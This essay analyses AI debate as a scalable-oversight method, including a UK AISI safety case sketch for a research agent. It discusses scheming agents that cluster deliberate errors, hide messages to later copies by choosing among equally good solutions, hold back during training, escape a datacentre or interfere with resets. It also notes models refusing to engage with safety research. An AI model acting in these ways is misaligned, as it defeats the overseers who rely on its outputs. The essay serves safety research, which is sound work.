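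As with the long board game, debate would be useless if unsupported admissions always won, but even some leniency would distort the answers. If an unsupported admission wins 70% of the time, a debater will risk a real answer only when it expects to win more often than that. Hubinger says of doing nothing that it is quite safe but doesn't help, and the same is true of a system that never commits itself. (Declining to answer because a mistake would be dangerous is a different matter, to do with safety.)

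A debater can also admit partial ignorance. Christiano, replying to abramdemski, said that in a very short debate "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X", because the judge has only learned that the reasons for X look plausible. He added that judges in OpenAI's experiments were supposed to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. A debater whose arguments are simple enough to establish in the time available is more helpful than one whose arguments would fit the opposite conclusion equally well, and usually wins.

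### Useful to whom?

Leike and colleagues have the user read the transcript and pick the winner. They hope that at equilibrium both debaters try to be helpful to that user. They limit their agenda to one system and one user, and leave out the question of whose preferences should count, which they call the "preference payload".

In training, the judge will often be someone other than the user, perhaps a paid rater or a model that imitates one. If the raters love surfing, Hawaii will keep winning, and the model will recommend it even to a user who can't swim. Another of Irving and colleagues' sample questions is "Should we interview Eve?", with her résumé attached. The employer asks the question and a rater may judge the debate, but the answer also matters to Eve, who has no part in either. If her interests conflict with the employer's, the phrase "most useful" hides a moral choice between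 them.

The natural reply is to add the user to the instructions, so that the winner is the debater who gave the most useful true answer for the person who asked, in the circumstances described. Irving and colleagues allow a question to include context, so it can mention that the user doesn't swim. Bob can then argue that Hawaii is a poor choice for this user, and the judge can see that he is right without sharing the user's tastes. This works to the extent that users can say what they want. Leike and colleagues observe that people are usually not very aware of all their preferences, and a debater can't appeal to a preference that nobody has mentioned.

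The reply also assumes that judges will follow their instructions. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, an essay on the same forum, argues that judges often won't when the debaters are very capable. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that it would work. A judge who cares about consequences will want to reward Bob. One commenter objected that the judge has already read Bob's plan and could use it while still voting for Alice. The essay's answer is that the vote also trains the debaters, and the judge may want more answers like Bob's. Bob could say "4" and then describe his plan, but if answers have a length limit, even the "4" takes up space he could use for something more valuable.

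On this argument, "useful" comes to mean useful for the world as the judge sees it, not just useful to the person who asked, and the question no longer matters. The essay's author is more than 99% confident that this is a problem for perfect play with such judges, but only 70% confident that it has no trivial fix and can't safely be ignored in practice. Another commenter objected that if ignoring the question is a bad result, a rational judge will refuse to reward it. The author replied that ignoring the question will sometimes be the right decision. If someone asks when to have lunch and the building is on fire, "There's a fire!" is a better response than "one o'clock". Such justified departures from the question make it harder to spot the ones where a debater has manipulated the judge.

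The most practical remedy in the essay is to restrict debaters to yes or no, or to a fixed list of answers. Bob then can't include his plan in the answer itself. But when the question rests on a misunderstanding, the most helpful reply is to point that out, and a fixed list excludes that reply.

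## Third view: the winner should be the verdict reached after every argument is heard

A judge who votes for Bob's catastrophe plan instead of "4" may regret the vote after hearing what is wrong with the plan. The judge would be applying the same standards to more arguments. On the third view, the winning answer should be the judge's considered verdict, meaning the answer those standards yield when applied to every argument, reply and counter-reply in the full argument tree.

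The considered verdict can differ from the truth. Suppose eleven passengers were seasick on the first ferry to Bali, and nobody recorded it. The true answer to "How many were seasick?" is eleven. But a judge who heard every argument would have no reason to choose eleven over twelve, so the considered verdict is that nobody knows, which is also what most people would want an AI system to answer. The considered verdict can also differ from what the judge finds useful at the time, because it doesn't depend on which points come up in one debate.

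### A computation too expensive to run

Buhl and colleagues rely on this idea in their argument that an AI research agent trained through debate would be safe to use. They want to show that the agent mostly gives correct answers, but nobody has correct answers to check against for the questions that matter. They therefore compare debate with an imaginary computation called M. M constructs a tree of every possible argument and counterargument, down to some maximum depth, and a simulated human judge gives a verdict on every path through it.

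Nobody could run M. Even if debaters chose from only 20 statements at each turn of a ten-turn debate, M would require a verdict on each of about ten trillion possible sequences of statements. An actual debate follows just one sequence and requires one verdict.

Buhl and colleagues have to argue both that well-played debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are true for most questions of the relevant kind. Either claim can be false while the other is true. Debate will give different answers from M if the debaters overlook good replies, however wise the judges are. And if the judges are wrong about something, debaters who play perfectly will reproduce M's wrong answer.

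The two claims also need different evidence. Whether debate matches M depends on the rules and the debaters' abilities, and Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof that it does. They see the main threat as obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaws neither debater can feasibly locate. M would expose such a flaw by expanding every branch, but a debate might never reach it.

No theorem about games can establish that M is right, because that depends on people and the world. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates in fields such as mathematics and comparing the verdicts with known answers, though they admit that good results might not carry over to questions without known answers. They expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. People may misjudge the facts, and the model that imitates them may mispredict what they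 would say.

M could go wrong even if every verdict were sound. An experienced researcher may sense that an experiment will fail without being able to give an argument that would convince anyone else, and M has no way to use this knowledge. M could also accept a false claim if a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. Suppose Alice argues that a trip to Bali fits the judge's budget because Bali is cheap and cheap trips fit the budget. In "Bali is cheap", the word means cheaper than last year, while in "cheap trips fit the budget" it means under $1,000. A judge who sees only one statement at a time will approve both. Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination would catch this trick, but that the protocol they base their argument on would not.

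### Four verdicts

A small tree shows how M works and how it can fail. The question is whether Bali is a good choice for this judge. Alice says yes and can give one of two arguments, and Bob can answer each with one of two rebuttals. A verdict of 1 means Alice's argument survives the rebuttal, and 0 means it doesn't.

| Alice's argument | Bob's rebuttal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The sea is warm enough for swimming | February is the rainy season | 1 |
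| The sea is warm enough for swimming | Some beaches have strong currents | 1 |
| The flight is short | The airport is far from the hotels | 1 |
| The flight is short | The flight takes 20 hours | 0 |

Bob will choose the rebuttal that is worst for Alice, so each argument is worth the lower of its two verdicts. Alice will choose the better argument, so the value of the whole tree is

max(min(1, 1), min(1, 0)) = max(1, 0) = 1.

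The considered verdict is yes. In a debate, Alice would mention the warm sea, and the judge would side with her whichever rebuttal Bob tried. The judge would give one verdict instead of four. But debate reproduces M only if the debaters play well. If Alice talked about the flight instead, Bob would point out that it takes 20 hours, and she would lose although M supports her.

Now suppose the judge is too easily frightened by the currents and wrongly gives that rebuttal a 0. The value becomes

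max(min(1, 0), min(1, 0)) = 0.

One wrong verdict out of four has reversed the answer. Good play doesn't help, because a well-trained Bob will bring up the currents every time. But a single wrong verdict on the flight wouldn't change the answer, since Alice could still win with the warm sea. If each of the four verdicts has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, M gives the wrong answer about 17% of the time.

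Larger trees can be much worse. Suppose Alice has one sound argument, Bob has 100 bad rebuttals, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each rebuttal. Alice's argument survives all 100 only about 37% of the time. Hearing every argument gives a fallible judge more chances to make a mistake, and Bob's training rewards him for finding them, so in such cases the considered verdict may be worse than a hasty one.

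The damage depends on how M combines the verdicts. Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. If 50 papers do, one wrong verdict about a paper can reverse the result, but if 66 do, it takes 17. (Li and colleagues would let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is as fragile as the 50-paper one.)

No single judge in M hears every argument, because each verdict comes from a judge who has followed only one path. Suppose the judge has $2,000 to spend. One rebuttal is that the flights to Bali cost $1,200, and another is that the hotel costs $1,200. The judge could afford either expense alone, so Alice's case for Bali survives each rebuttal, but a person who heard both would stay at home. M gives the right verdict only if Bob can fit both expenses into one statement. The reflective equilibrium that Irving described to the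 Future of Life Institute, in which one person thinks about a question for a very long time, doesn't have this problem, but it is much harder to turn into a computation.

### Human judgement as an oracle

In the original theorem about debate, the judge is a program that anyone can inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, make the judge closer to a person by treating human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory means a black box that answers any question in one step. A program can use the oracle's answers but has no access to how they are produced.

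Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what is left. This plan is the program. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so each such decision is a question for the oracle. The correct result is whatever the plan would produce if people answered all of these questions.

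On this view, the correct answer is the verdict a judge would reach after hearing every argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, defines supervision as effective if it creates the same incentives as unlimited human judgement would.

If people always agree, the protocol is much like the earlier one, in which Alice writes out a computation and Bob disputes a single step, except that Alice predicts what people would say wherever the plan calls for human judgement. Checking the disputed step takes at most one question to the oracle.

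If the plan calls for 10,000 judgements, Alice predicts all of them and people make at most one. The predictions take no human time, because the debaters rely on what they learned about people in training. "Doubly efficient" means that the debate requires little work from both the judge and the debater who defends the correct answer. For a plan with T steps, that debater needs a number of steps roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theorem, both debaters may need unlimited computing power.

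People don't always agree, so in a second version Alice predicts how they will split. Suppose she says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters. If the study is sound but three quarters of people would mistakenly find a flaw in it, her prediction is still correct. Under the first view she would be helping to throw out good evidence, but under the third she has done what she should.

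Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the plan, but the number can still be large. It grows with the square of the plan's sensitivity, meaning how much the final result can shift when the individual judgements shift a little. For a plan whose result shifts no more than the judgements do, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. The constants come from a proof, and a practical system could presumably use much smaller ones, but debate clearly needs more human judgements when people disagree.

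The approach also needs a version of the task that people could check step by step, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to think one usually exists. Human judgement and what the AI system does are both computations, and under a widely held assumption in computer science, either can simulate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown can still be enormous. If the AI system solves a problem in a million steps and the version people can check takes the square of that, Alice would have to write out a trillion steps.

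### Why the proofs must survive a black box

Once human judgement is treated as an oracle, a proof about debate must still hold when the judge and both debaters can consult the oracle. Complexity theorists say such a proof relativises. The 2018 proof relativises because the quick check at the end of its chain of moves can include a question to a person.

One of the famous results that don't relativise, IP = PSPACE, seems to make Bob unnecessary, because it shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof converts logic into arithmetic by replacing true with 1, false with 0, and "x and y" with x × y. The checker catches lies by trying random numbers, such as x = 3 and y = 5. A false claim about the formula might look correct at 0 and 1, but it will almost certainly fail at a random point.

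This works for a formula, because 3 × 5 has a value, but it doesn't work for a human judge. The judge can say whether Bali is a good choice if the passport arrives in time, or if it doesn't, but nobody can say what to do if "the passport arrives in time" has the value 3. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, IP = PSPACE is false once black boxes are allowed. The PCP theorem, which lets a checker test a specially encoded proof by reading just three random bits, also fails in that case. Two competing debaters never need to ask the judge a meaningless question, which is a good theoretical reason for giving Alice an opponent.

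Treating people as black boxes also limits how efficient a protocol can be. Suppose Alice splits a claim into 99 subclaims, then splits every subclaim into 99 more, twice over. Checking everything would require 970,299 verdicts. If two thirds of the subclaims at each stage supposedly support the one above, and a majority decides, the best protocol needs roughly 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts to find a false subclaim, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses no information about human judgement except the answers it receives. They conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption. That seems reasonable, because people's judgements follow patterns. For example, a person who accepts a statistical method in one study will probably accept it in the next.

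The 20 bits in *Debate is efficient with your time* measure how much the judge reads, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that everyone knows how the judge works. They also show that the figure can't be much lower. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach only about a million different positions, so an answer that depends on every bit of a million-bit input requires reading about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three bits. They list how many questions about human values a debate would need as an open problem.

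### Amplification and HCH

Christiano also proposed HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an imaginary process that, like debate, tries to approximate a huge amount of human thought. A person receives a question and may pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who may pass on subquestions of their own, and so on. Each copy combines the answers it gets back, and the person at the top gives the final answer.

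Amplification is a way to train a model towards HCH. A person answers questions with the model's help, the model learns to imitate those answers, and the person then repeats the process with the improved model. Each round adds a layer of consultation, and perfect training would lead to HCH itself.

In a forum comment, Irving describes debate and amplification as two ways to speed up a large computation that one could, in principle, carry out in full by following every branch. He therefore divides the question of safety in two: whether the full computation is safe, even if slightly perturbed, and whether training produces one of these slightly perturbed versions. Buhl and colleagues make the same division, but they ask whether M's answers are true.

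HCH and M don't contain the same arguments, however. In HCH, people decide which subquestions to ask, so if nobody thinks of the passport, it never comes up. M includes every objection that fits within the length limit, including the passport, so it is less likely to miss something important. But it also includes every misleading objection, including many that no sensible person would think of, and Bob can use the most effective one. This makes M more exposed to manipulation than HCH.

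In both cases people judge small pieces of a larger argument, and some evidence suggests this is hard. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each participant saw only one step of an argument about a film review. The participants identified some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The experiment provides little evidence about how well people would do with help from a strong AI system, but it gives reason to doubt that small questions are always easy.

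Factored cognition is the hope that hard thinking can be split into small pieces, each of which somebody can handle without knowing the rest. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, abramdemski tries to do without it, and assumes instead that every dishonest argument has a defeater, a counterargument that exposes it. Under the essay's scoring rule, a debater does better by conceding honestly than by continuing a dishonest argument. Scores add up over the debate, so a debater who has lied once has no incentive to keep lying. In a zero-sum debate, by contrast, a dishonest debater does best to attack every honest argument, even if the chance of winning is slim.

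The essay also points out a weakness in its own scheme. Honest arguments may have pseudo-defeaters, which are objections that convince the judge at first but are wrong, and in that case honesty may not be the only equilibrium. The currents at Bali were a pseudo-defeater for the judge who was too easily frightened. If the tree had one more level, Alice could have named a sheltered beach and won the judge back. The chance to answer such objections is the best reason to prefer a considered verdict to an immediate one. Where the tree ends is still a worry, because Bob will try to make his misleading objection on the last move.

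### The charge of circularity

Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer, yet on the third view people's judgements determine the right answer. Zhang and colleagues remark that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras do so explicitly in one of their examples, an AI system that drafts laws and contracts, for which "correctness is defined by human judgement". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) studies problems where the answer is yes if and only if there is a proof that passes a check that can use human judgement. A mistaken belief can then become part of the right answer, as with the judge who thought 15 was prime.

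The best reply is that a judge's opinions can conflict with the judge's own standards. Someone who can test whether a number is prime has standards that determine how many primes there are up to 2^100, even though they could never count them all. If they guess the total, the guess can be wrong by their own standards. Similarly, an accountant who gets an unexpected total from a long column of figures should accept it if every addition is right. Debate can therefore give answers far beyond what the judge could work out alone, while relying on the judge only for small verdicts at the ends of the debate tree.

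This answers the objection for arithmetic, where the small verdicts are reliable. It is less convincing for the caffeine studies, where people may misjudge what counts as a flaw and may all err in the same direction. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes the assumption as "M(H) is safe", where H stands for the answers people actually give, mistakes included. To satisfy it, M has to query H often enough to correct for random errors and use different questions to get around systematic ones. Irving admits that this is a demanding requirement.

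He also makes clear that M's designers decide much of how it works, including whether it uses counterarguments, when it consults people and how those people are trained. This discretion may be a more serious problem than circularity. If two sensible designs give different answers to the same question, the judge's own standards don't determine which is the considered verdict, and somebody else has to choose.

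In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the judges' error rate on questions whose true answers nobody knows. Irving replied that spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which give some idea of how often ordinary judges are wrong. This is practical, but it compares quick human judgement with careful human judgement, so it won't reveal mistakes that the experts share.

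For questions of fact, Buhl and colleagues avoid this circularity by keeping truth as the target and treating M as a hypothesis about how to reach it. If a trial debate shows that the judges think 15 is prime, then M is wrong and somebody needs to correct the judges. Anyone who defines the right answer as M's output can't say that M is wrong. But Buhl and colleagues can take this position partly because they exclude questions that involve value judgements. If the question is whether Eve deserves an interview, there may be no independent correct answer to test M against.

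## Fourth view: the winner should be an answer that is safe to act on

Buhl and colleagues want correct answers because they hope to show that an AI system will not autonomously take actions that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is able to. On the fourth view, this purpose sets the standard for winning, so a winning answer must be one that people can safely act on.

Two answers can be equally far from the truth but not equally safe to act on. Suppose a passport takes five weeks to arrive. Answers of two weeks and eight weeks are both wrong by three weeks, but a traveller who believes eight will only apply earlier than necessary, while one who believes two may miss the flight.

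The harm also depends on how people use the answer. If an AI research assistant recommends a poor setting for one experiment in a thousand, somebody will probably notice and run the experiment again. But if one in a thousand of the programs it writes contains a hidden way for it to escape its owners' control, even one such program may be unacceptable. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a standard of truth alone would not distinguish them. One drawback of a safety standard is that nobody can tell whether an answer is safe from the question and the answer alone.

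### Four claims

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The safety case has four claims.

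1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the company uses the agent, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, because training continues.
4. In this setting, an agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claims 1 to 3 are about correctness, and claim 2 relies on M, the imaginary computation that considers every argument. Harm appears only in claim 4, so that is where the argument moves from truth to safety.

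To support it, Buhl and colleagues list three ways the agent could do serious damage: sabotaging research with false papers, smuggling out malicious code, and escaping from the datacentre. They work through only the sabotage. They argue that Z, the smallest number of bad actions that would make the sabotage succeed, is fairly large because a false paper would have to get past repeated checks. They also argue that the agent makes too few errors in one run to reach Z.

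Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which also posted a version of it on a forum. In the comments there, one of them called claim 4 "the weakest part" of the argument. The company might not keep up its precautions, for instance because the agent persuades somebody to relax them. The team had spent less time on this claim because they hope eventually to cover more dangerous settings, which will need a different argument.

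### What makes a setting low-stakes

The idea behind claim 4 comes from Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A setting is low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much, so people care only about the system's average behavior over a long time. In such a setting, AI systems can't quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training. If they start to behave badly, people have time to retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

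Christiano makes this precise with two numbers. The first, ρ (rho), is the most that any single decision can change how well things turn out. The second, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before training can respond. Their product, ρk, is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. If each decision can lose at most £1,000 and the system makes 100 decisions before retraining responds, ρk is £100,000. A company with billions at risk could treat that as low-stakes, but a corner shop could not.

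The goal is to limit the system's regret, meaning how much worse things turn out than if an aligned system had made every decision. After T decisions, Christiano wants the regret to be at most a constant times

ρk√T.

The square root matters because it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If ρk is 1 and we ignore the constant, the total regret after 100 decisions is at most 10, or 0.1 per decision. After 10,000 decisions it is at most 100, or 0.01 per decision. The system keeps making mistakes, but its average regret per decision falls.

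This calculation requires a way to measure how much damage each decision does on its own. Christiano values a decision by how well things would go if the system made it and then behaved perfectly from then on. Suppose perfect behaviour from the start would be worth 100. After a bad first decision, the best that can still happen is worth 97, and after a bad second decision it is worth 95. The first decision loses 3 and the second loses 2, for a total regret of 5. Training can therefore work on one decision at a time, without planning for the whole future.

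The bound is proved only for convex problems, where the training score forms a single smooth valley and going downhill always leads to the bottom. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects, but has not proved, that something similar holds for neural networks anyway, on the grounds that the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find.

He also assumes, for the sake of the argument, that the training score measures the value of each decision perfectly. Debate can't promise this, so Buhl and colleagues add a term for the errors that remain at equilibrium. The regret is then at most a constant times

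ρk√T + ρε′T.

The added term grows in proportion to T. If ρ and k are both 1 and ε′ is 0.1%, the added term is 10 after 10,000 decisions, while the other term is 100. Both are 1,000 after a million decisions, and after 100 million the added term is 100,000 and the other is 10,000. More training reduces the losses from learning but not the losses from errors that the judges reward, so a long deployment needs a much better judge than a short one.

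Low stakes limit how fast things can go wrong, but the damage can still add up. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand the steps, because retraining corrects only what people have recognised as bad, either on their own or through a debate.

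### Ten bad outputs in 10,000

Suppose the agent produces 10,000 outputs in one run and 0.1% of its outputs are bad. The expected number of bad outputs is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

If it takes 50 bad outputs to cause a disaster, ten are harmless. If one is enough and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

Bringing this down to 1% would take an error rate of about one in a million. Judging safety from an error rate therefore requires an estimate of Z.

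If errors were independent, the case with Z = 50 would be extremely safe, because the chance of 50 or more in a run would be less than one in a billion billion. But Buhl and colleagues don't assume independence. Training removes the errors that judges catch and leaves the ones they miss. A scheming system, one that hides its goals, could produce harmful outputs only in those cases. Since nobody knows where the judges fail or what the results would be, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible and that the errors may all be part of one plan.

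In its research agenda (2025), the alignment team at UK AISI explains why mathematics alone isn't enough. Learning theory typically guarantees success in all but a small fraction of cases and treats the failures as random, but in the worst case the AI system chooses which cases to fail. Elsewhere, UK AISI lists as an open problem how to ensure that the errors left after training have no pattern that could subvert what people intend.

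The difference is large even if the average error rate is exactly right. An agent that behaves perfectly in four runs and produces 50 bad outputs in the fifth averages 10 per run. If we know only the average, the chance of reaching Z bad outputs in a given run can be as high as 10 divided by Z.

| Bad outputs needed for disaster (Z) | Chance per run if errors are independent | Highest possible chance with the same average |
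|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 100% |
| 20 | about 0.3% | 50% |
| 50 | less than one in a billion billion | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 1% |

Buhl and colleagues describe calculating whether the agent can reach Z as straightforward. It is straightforward if something prevents errors from clustering, but an average error rate doesn't ensure that. They plan to reset the datacentre so that the agent can't accumulate errors across runs, but errors could still cluster within a run. They also concede that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating, because they are the same system and reason alike.

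The company's final check has a similar weakness. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate catches flaws that a single debate missed by chance, but not flaws that the judges would never recognise.

### When the protocol returns no answer

A system that never answers anything has an error rate of zero. It satisfies claim 4 whatever Z is, and it is useless.

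The same conflict arises, less absurdly, in prover-estimator debate, the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob says how probable each one is. To beat him, Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. Suppose her argument depends on 20 steps all being right, and Bob cautiously gives each a probability of 95%. If he treats the steps as independent, he gives the whole argument only a 36% chance of being right. Alice may lose even though every step is sound, because the result depends so heavily on small differences in the probabilities.

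*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* accepts this loss deliberately. The rules can't distinguish a sound argument of this fragile kind from a false one whose flaw nobody can find, so they reject both. Alice can still win if she finds another argument for the same conclusion that doesn't depend on such small differences. Otherwise, according to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol returns no answer. They conclude that stability, the condition that small changes in the probabilities don't change the result, is necessary for usefulness but perhaps not for safety.

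This is an advantage of safety as a target. If the winner had to be the true answer, rejecting a true claim would count as a failure. Here it only causes a delay, which is usually tolerable in AI research. But if someone smells gas and asks whether to leave the building, giving no answer may be the most dangerous response.

Too much caution can also be unsafe indirectly. In the comments on UK AISI's forum version, Wei Dai and one of the sketch's authors discussed what would happen if human judges couldn't handle the questions people most needed to ask. The author hoped the protocol would report its uncertainty, but he admitted that it wouldn't be competitive if this happened too often. A company might then switch to a system that always gives an answer but has no safety case.

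### True answers that do harm

Suppose the agent writes in a paper that its new monitoring tool caught all 40 test attacks. This is true, but the 40 attacks were variations on one trick, and the agent knows of another that would get past the tool. If the debate is about whether the paper contains any false statements, the agent will deservedly win, and a company that relies on the tool will be in danger.

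Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debates about a finished paper may miss true but misleading claims. They would also hold debates about the agent's actions while it works, so that Bob could object when it chose 40 versions of the same attack. This helps more when one action is visibly bad than when each action is harmless by itself and only the combination does harm. True statements in the debate transcript can also mislead. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not fix everything a transcript conveys.

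A true answer can also be harmful because of why the system chose it. In an example from *Unexploitable search*, researchers ask the system which experiments to run first. Its advice is sound as far as it goes, but it systematically leaves out whatever the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that a judge comparing the two would prefer advice that pointed out the oversight, so training should reward that advice instead. The objection works whenever people can recognise an oversight once somebody explains it. A reply gave two harder cases, one where a convincing explanation is difficult to find and another where the danger builds up over many steps while each judge sees only one.

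The choice among correct answers can even carry a message. If a programming task has 1,024 equally good solutions, choosing one conveys 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. A thousand such choices convey 10,000 bits, enough for about 1,250 characters of ordinary text. An agent could use this to leave instructions for a later copy of itself. Resetting the datacentre wouldn't erase them if the company gave the next copy the earlier code to work on.

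None of these outputs is wrong, so none counts towards ε. An agent could have an error rate of zero and still mislead its users in every paper. Claim 4 needs a limit on harmful outputs, but claims 1 to 3 limit only the number of incorrect ones. Rewarding the most useful true answer would partly solve this, because a warning about an overlooked problem is useful, but it would work only where the judge can see what is missing.

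### Training that finds the best play

Claim 2 guarantees few errors only near an equilibrium. If Bob hasn't learned how to expose Alice's false answers, she can keep winning with them, and the mathematics gives no limit on how often she is wrong.

The proof for prover-estimator debate gives an idea of how near training must come. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5δ, as long as (among other conditions) neither debater is missing out on more than

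δ / s^(d+1)

of reward. Here d is the depth of the argument, and s measures how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the claim above them. To guarantee an error rate of 0.1%, δ has to be 0.02%. If s is 4 and the argument is five levels deep, the reward that either debater misses must be less than about 0.00000005, when the last round alone can be worth 1. Training might well give good answers without coming this close, but the theorem wouldn't be the reason.

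Exploration hacking is another obstacle besides lack of skill, since Bob may know a good objection and never try it. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* also warns that systems may hold back this way. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. They say nobody knows how to obtain one.

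A critic on the forum doubted that this makes the problem much easier. Suppose the system knows a password that people could check but would never guess. Training can't reward the system for revealing the password until it has done so once, and a random search would have to cover about 2 × 10^28 possibilities if the password had 20 lower-case letters. A guarantee that covered such cases would ensure that the system tells people anything it knows that they could verify. The critic thought that achieving such a guarantee would involve most of the difficulty of alignment.

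One co-author of the sketch justified the requirement by arguing that if Bob deliberately ignores a flaw, he would earn more by pointing it out, so a better strategy exists and somebody could find it. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on flaws that he had ignored. This is a sensible test for ordinary gaps in skill. It is much weaker against the password, because if Bob is determined not to try something, he may still not try it during the extra training. Alice's reward would then hardly fall, just as if he had ignored nothing.

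### Training that continues in use

An agent that plays well in training may not play well afterwards. Researchers may start asking different questions, or the agent may have behaved well only to get through training. So Buhl and colleagues would keep running debates on every answer and action while the company uses the agent, and retrain it at regular intervals, so that it has the same incentives in use as in training.

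How often the company retrains matters as much as whether it does. Suppose it takes 50 bad actions to cause a disaster (Z = 50) and the company retrains after every 100 actions (k = 100). An agent that suddenly starts to misbehave could cause the disaster before the first correction. To prevent this, k has to be smaller than Z, and probably much smaller, since one round of retraining may not fix the problem. Retraining may also make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent may need fewer bad actions to do the same harm, so the company would have to re-estimate Z as the agent improved.

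If a single action can cause the disaster or disable training, continued training can't prevent the disaster, because the correction comes too late or not at all. Stakes are low only if the agent can't disable training quickly, so something other than training must also protect the training process, such as locks on the datacentre and people who follow the rules.

### From safe answers to an aligned system

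If all of this worked, the company would have answers it could safely use, but not necessarily an aligned system. Claim 4 makes the worst-case assumption that the agent wants to cause as much harm as possible and simply has too few chances. Because the argument would still hold for such an agent, it can't show that the company doesn't have one. Buhl and colleagues say it is debatable whether their sketch is about alignment or control, which means keeping a system safe even if its goals are bad.

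Watching the system behave well doesn't settle the question either. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) set four frontier models to work as coding assistants in an AI lab and checked whether the models sabotaged safety research, which is the kind of behavior the sketch is meant to rule out. They found no confirmed case, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage. Refusing is safe but unhelpful, like a protocol that returns no answer.

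Such results help rule out a model that would misbehave whenever it could, but they provide little evidence about whether a model is waiting for a better opportunity. Suppose researchers think a system is equally likely to be aligned or to be waiting, and that a waiting system passes 99% of tests. Passing one test raises the probability that the system is aligned from 50% to about 50.3%.

Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful about a proof. They think that if a theorem showed that a system's error rate was very low, people should put significant weight on the system being close to aligned in practice. People may also overlook severe errors less often than trivial ones, in which case the errors that survive training would be mostly harmless. That is plausible for accidental errors, but a system that chose its errors would look for severe ones that people would overlook.

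Correct answers would still be valuable as a step towards alignment. The alignment team at UK AISI points out that many routes to large-scale harm depend on deception, and that people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would do damage. They could also use the system to research the rest of the alignment problem with less fear of sabotage. But the team says honesty isn't enough, since an AI doing research can be honest and still be wrong.

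In a high-stakes setting, people may not get a second chance, so it matters a great deal whether the system is aligned. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the system propose many actions and checking them before it carries one out. UK AISI's alignment team suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single output determines the result. Both would work well against random errors. If three independent answers are each wrong 0.1% of the time, a majority of them is wrong about three times in a million. But if three copies of a scheming system all deliberately fail on the same question, the majority is wrong as often as each copy is.

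## Can debaters with limited computing power be held to truth, or only to honesty?

A system that deliberately answers a question wrongly can give the same reply as one that doesn't know the answer. Training might stop the first system from lying. But no reward can make a debater report a fact it has never learned, or finish a calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe. Real debaters have limited knowledge and computing power, so honesty may be the most anyone can require of them.

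### Correct, honest and calibrated

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the debater believes. Calibration describes a debater's whole record of answers given with probabilities. A debater is calibrated if about 90% of the claims it rates as 90% likely are true, and likewise for every other percentage.

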